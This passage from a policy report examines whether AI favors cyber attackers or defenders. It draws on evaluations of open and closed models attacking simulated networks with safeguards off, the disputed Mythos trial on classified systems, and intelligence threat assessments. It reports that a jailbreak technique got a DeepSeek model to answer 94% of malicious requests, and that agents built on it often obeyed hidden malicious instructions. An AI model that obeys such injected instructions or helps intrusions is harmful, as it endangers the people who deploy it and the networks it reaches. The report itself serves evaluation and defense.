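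The research organization Epoch AI has estimated the gap between open and closed models for cybersecurity alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This is close enough to CAISI's figure to make both more believable.

The lag looks shorter when measured by the first time a model from each country completed a whole attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. The Chinese model Kimi K3 finished it about three months later, but in only one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven of ten.

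Occasional success may be enough for a criminal who can attack many networks. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one break-in over ten attempts is about 65%. Ten trials are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. Still, some attacks may become possible well before a model's average score has caught up. Defenders have less use for a tool that works one time in ten, especially if its failures disrupt their own systems.

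### Safeguards and undefended networks

CAISI and UK AISI turned off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. The scores therefore reflect what a thief or an approved partner might get from these models, while ordinary customers get a version that refuses more. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

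For a criminal without special access, the weaker model could therefore be more useful. CAISI's 2025 evaluation is consistent with this. When tested with a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. This endangers anyone who installs such an agent, including a defender who chooses it because it is free.

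UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged limits to what The Last Ones could show. The network had no one defending it and no defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. The two organizations concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

Tests of newer models partly resolve this reservation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported results from a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both models broke in on every completed run, again with safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. Although the test was British rather than federal, its results make CAISI's summer scores a poor guide to what American models can do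 now.

### The trial of Mythos on classified systems

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026, although leaders of the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, insisted that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

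SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes an internal exercise in which testers played attackers, reportedly using Mythos. Some people on social media mistook the exercise for an AI hacking the NSA. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

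The official also described a less dramatic result than Warner had, saying that Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A list of flaws is as useful to the people who must fix them as to an attacker, whereas "broke into" implies that the model or its operators got past the defenses.

Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defense editor, quoted Warner's words in an article and later regretted not adding caveats. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, he confirmed on June 21 that the quotation was accurate. But he thought readers would be wrong to take it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". This was his own judgment, and he did not claim to know how the test had worked.

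Neither main account is easy to check. Warner was repeating what a general had told him in private, and the official spoke anonymously and had an obvious reason to play down weaknesses in classified systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. The public still does not know:

- which systems the testers examined, and what access they had at the start
- how many flaws Mythos found, and how serious they were
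- how much the human testers and their other tools contributed
- whether anyone defending the systems noticed the attack
- whether the agencies have since fixed the flaws

The government normally keeps classified networks separate from the internet, so a foreign spy would first have to get inside. If the testers started inside, the trial is better evidence of how far an intruder could go than of how easily one could get in.

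Warner's comparison with weeks suggests that earlier tests by people alone were much slower, but no one has published those results. Even if he was right, the trial would not show that Mythos helps attackers more than defenders. The government used the model on its own systems before an enemy could, the kind of head start Executive Order 14409 was meant to provide. If the agencies fixed what it found, their systems became safer.

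More such trials probably followed. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, though its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, so it would want access to every model whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

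### What the intelligence agencies told Congress

Intelligence agencies can sometimes see how foreign attackers use AI, which laboratory tests cannot show. They publish their main conclusions in an Annual Threat Assessment.

Small Wars Journal (2026) compares the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the government's threat assessment. The first emphasized rivalry between states and global instability, and the second emphasized hostile acts that fall short of war. The 2026 edition focused more on immediate dangers, such as hacking and new technology that could disrupt infrastructure, supply chains or decision-making systems. This shift suggests growing concern about cyberattacks, but it does not show that the government thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders.

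The 2026 edition made AI more prominent. It calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Both phrases are about strategic rivalry in general.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, addressed hacking more directly when she presented the assessment to the Senate on March 18. After listing China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, she said that AI innovation "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She then said that both "cyber operators and defenders" would use AI tools to become faster and more effective.

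The first statement suggests that AI favors attackers, while in the second it helps both sides alike. Both can be true, because attacks can become faster and more numerous even as defenders improve. Gabbard did not say whether attackers or defenders would improve more.

Her only example was an extortion campaign in August 2025, in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The campaign shows that attackers had moved beyond the modest experiments that Microsoft and OpenAI reported in early 2024. But one campaign cannot show how common such attacks were, or whether these attackers would have failed without AI.

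The purpose of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) also limits what it can show about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Congress requires a report on threats to the country, so a long account of how AI helps American defenders would be out of place. The assessment also focuses on the following year. Even a correct forecast could mislead readers about the longer term if the advantage later shifts to defenders, as the National Academies' experts thought possible.

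The forecast was also soon out of date, because it used information available up to March 14, 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the next month. Defense One reports that by June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defense. That warning was more urgent than Gabbard's statement but no clearer about whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

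CISA officials took a clearer position that month, writing that defenders were already struggling. They cited figures on slow patching, which are better evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders than most model tests because they measure how defenders actually perform. The figures do not show how much of the difficulty was due to AI, since organizations patched slowly long before AI could write exploits.

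### Why a capability score cannot settle the balance

By early December 2026, no federal body appeared to have published a measure of whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. The classified test for covered frontier models would not provide one either because, like CAISI's tests, it measures what a model can do.

Officials have more data on hacking ability partly because it is easier to measure. A tester can count how many of 41 flaws a model exploits, but it is much harder to count the break-ins a hospital avoided by installing a patch. The National Academies describe a similar problem in the internet's early years, when people could easily show what new technology could do but found security harder to measure and often neglected it.

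The same test score can fit opposite conclusions. As an invented example, suppose attackers without AI succeed in 20% of their attempts against ordinary company networks.

| Who has AI | Success rate if AI favors attackers | Success rate if AI favors defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% | 20% |
| Attackers only | 60% | 60% |
| Both sides | 35% | 12% |

A test on a network with no defenders, such as The Last Ones, comes closest to the middle row, which is the same in both columns. To find out which column is correct, testers would have to give defenders AI as well and let them respond to the attack.

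Many organizations have no AI defenses, so even that result would not describe the whole country. In the right-hand column, AI favors defenders when both sides have it, but attackers would still succeed more often on average than before AI unless about 83% of targets had AI defenses.

A useful measure of the balance would need several kinds of data, and only some of them exist.

| What to measure | Closest public evidence | What is missing |
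|---|---|---|
| Time to build an exploit | ExploitBench | Elapsed time, since the published scores record only how far a model gets |
| Time to write a correct patch | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Results for the same flaws that attackers try to exploit |
| Time to install a patch | Verizon's 43-day median for flaws known to be exploited | Regular figures by sector, compared with use of AI |
| Success against defended networks | The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Defenders who use AI and fight back |
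| Use of AI by each side | Scattered incident reports and surveys | Regular counts of AI-enabled attacks and of organizations with AI defenses |

CAISI and UK AISI could fill one gap fairly soon by adding defensive agents to their existing simulated networks. They would need to run each network with AI on neither side, one side and both sides, and repeat the runs with new models. They should also count the services that defenders accidentally knock offline, since a defense that shuts down a hospital's own computers has largely failed.

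Patch installation times and real attacks would be harder to measure, because thousands of companies hold the data and have reasons to keep it private. The delayed rule on reporting serious incidents would help measure attacks on critical infrastructure, but it would miss attacks that nobody detects. Victims also often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Analysts could partly avoid this second problem by tracking measures that don't require identifying AI, such as the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack, and the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched when that first attack occurs.

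Collection of such figures would have to start before most defenders adopt AI, so that analysts have a baseline like the one Katie Moussouris wanted for the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The senators' proposed contest could supply part of that baseline.
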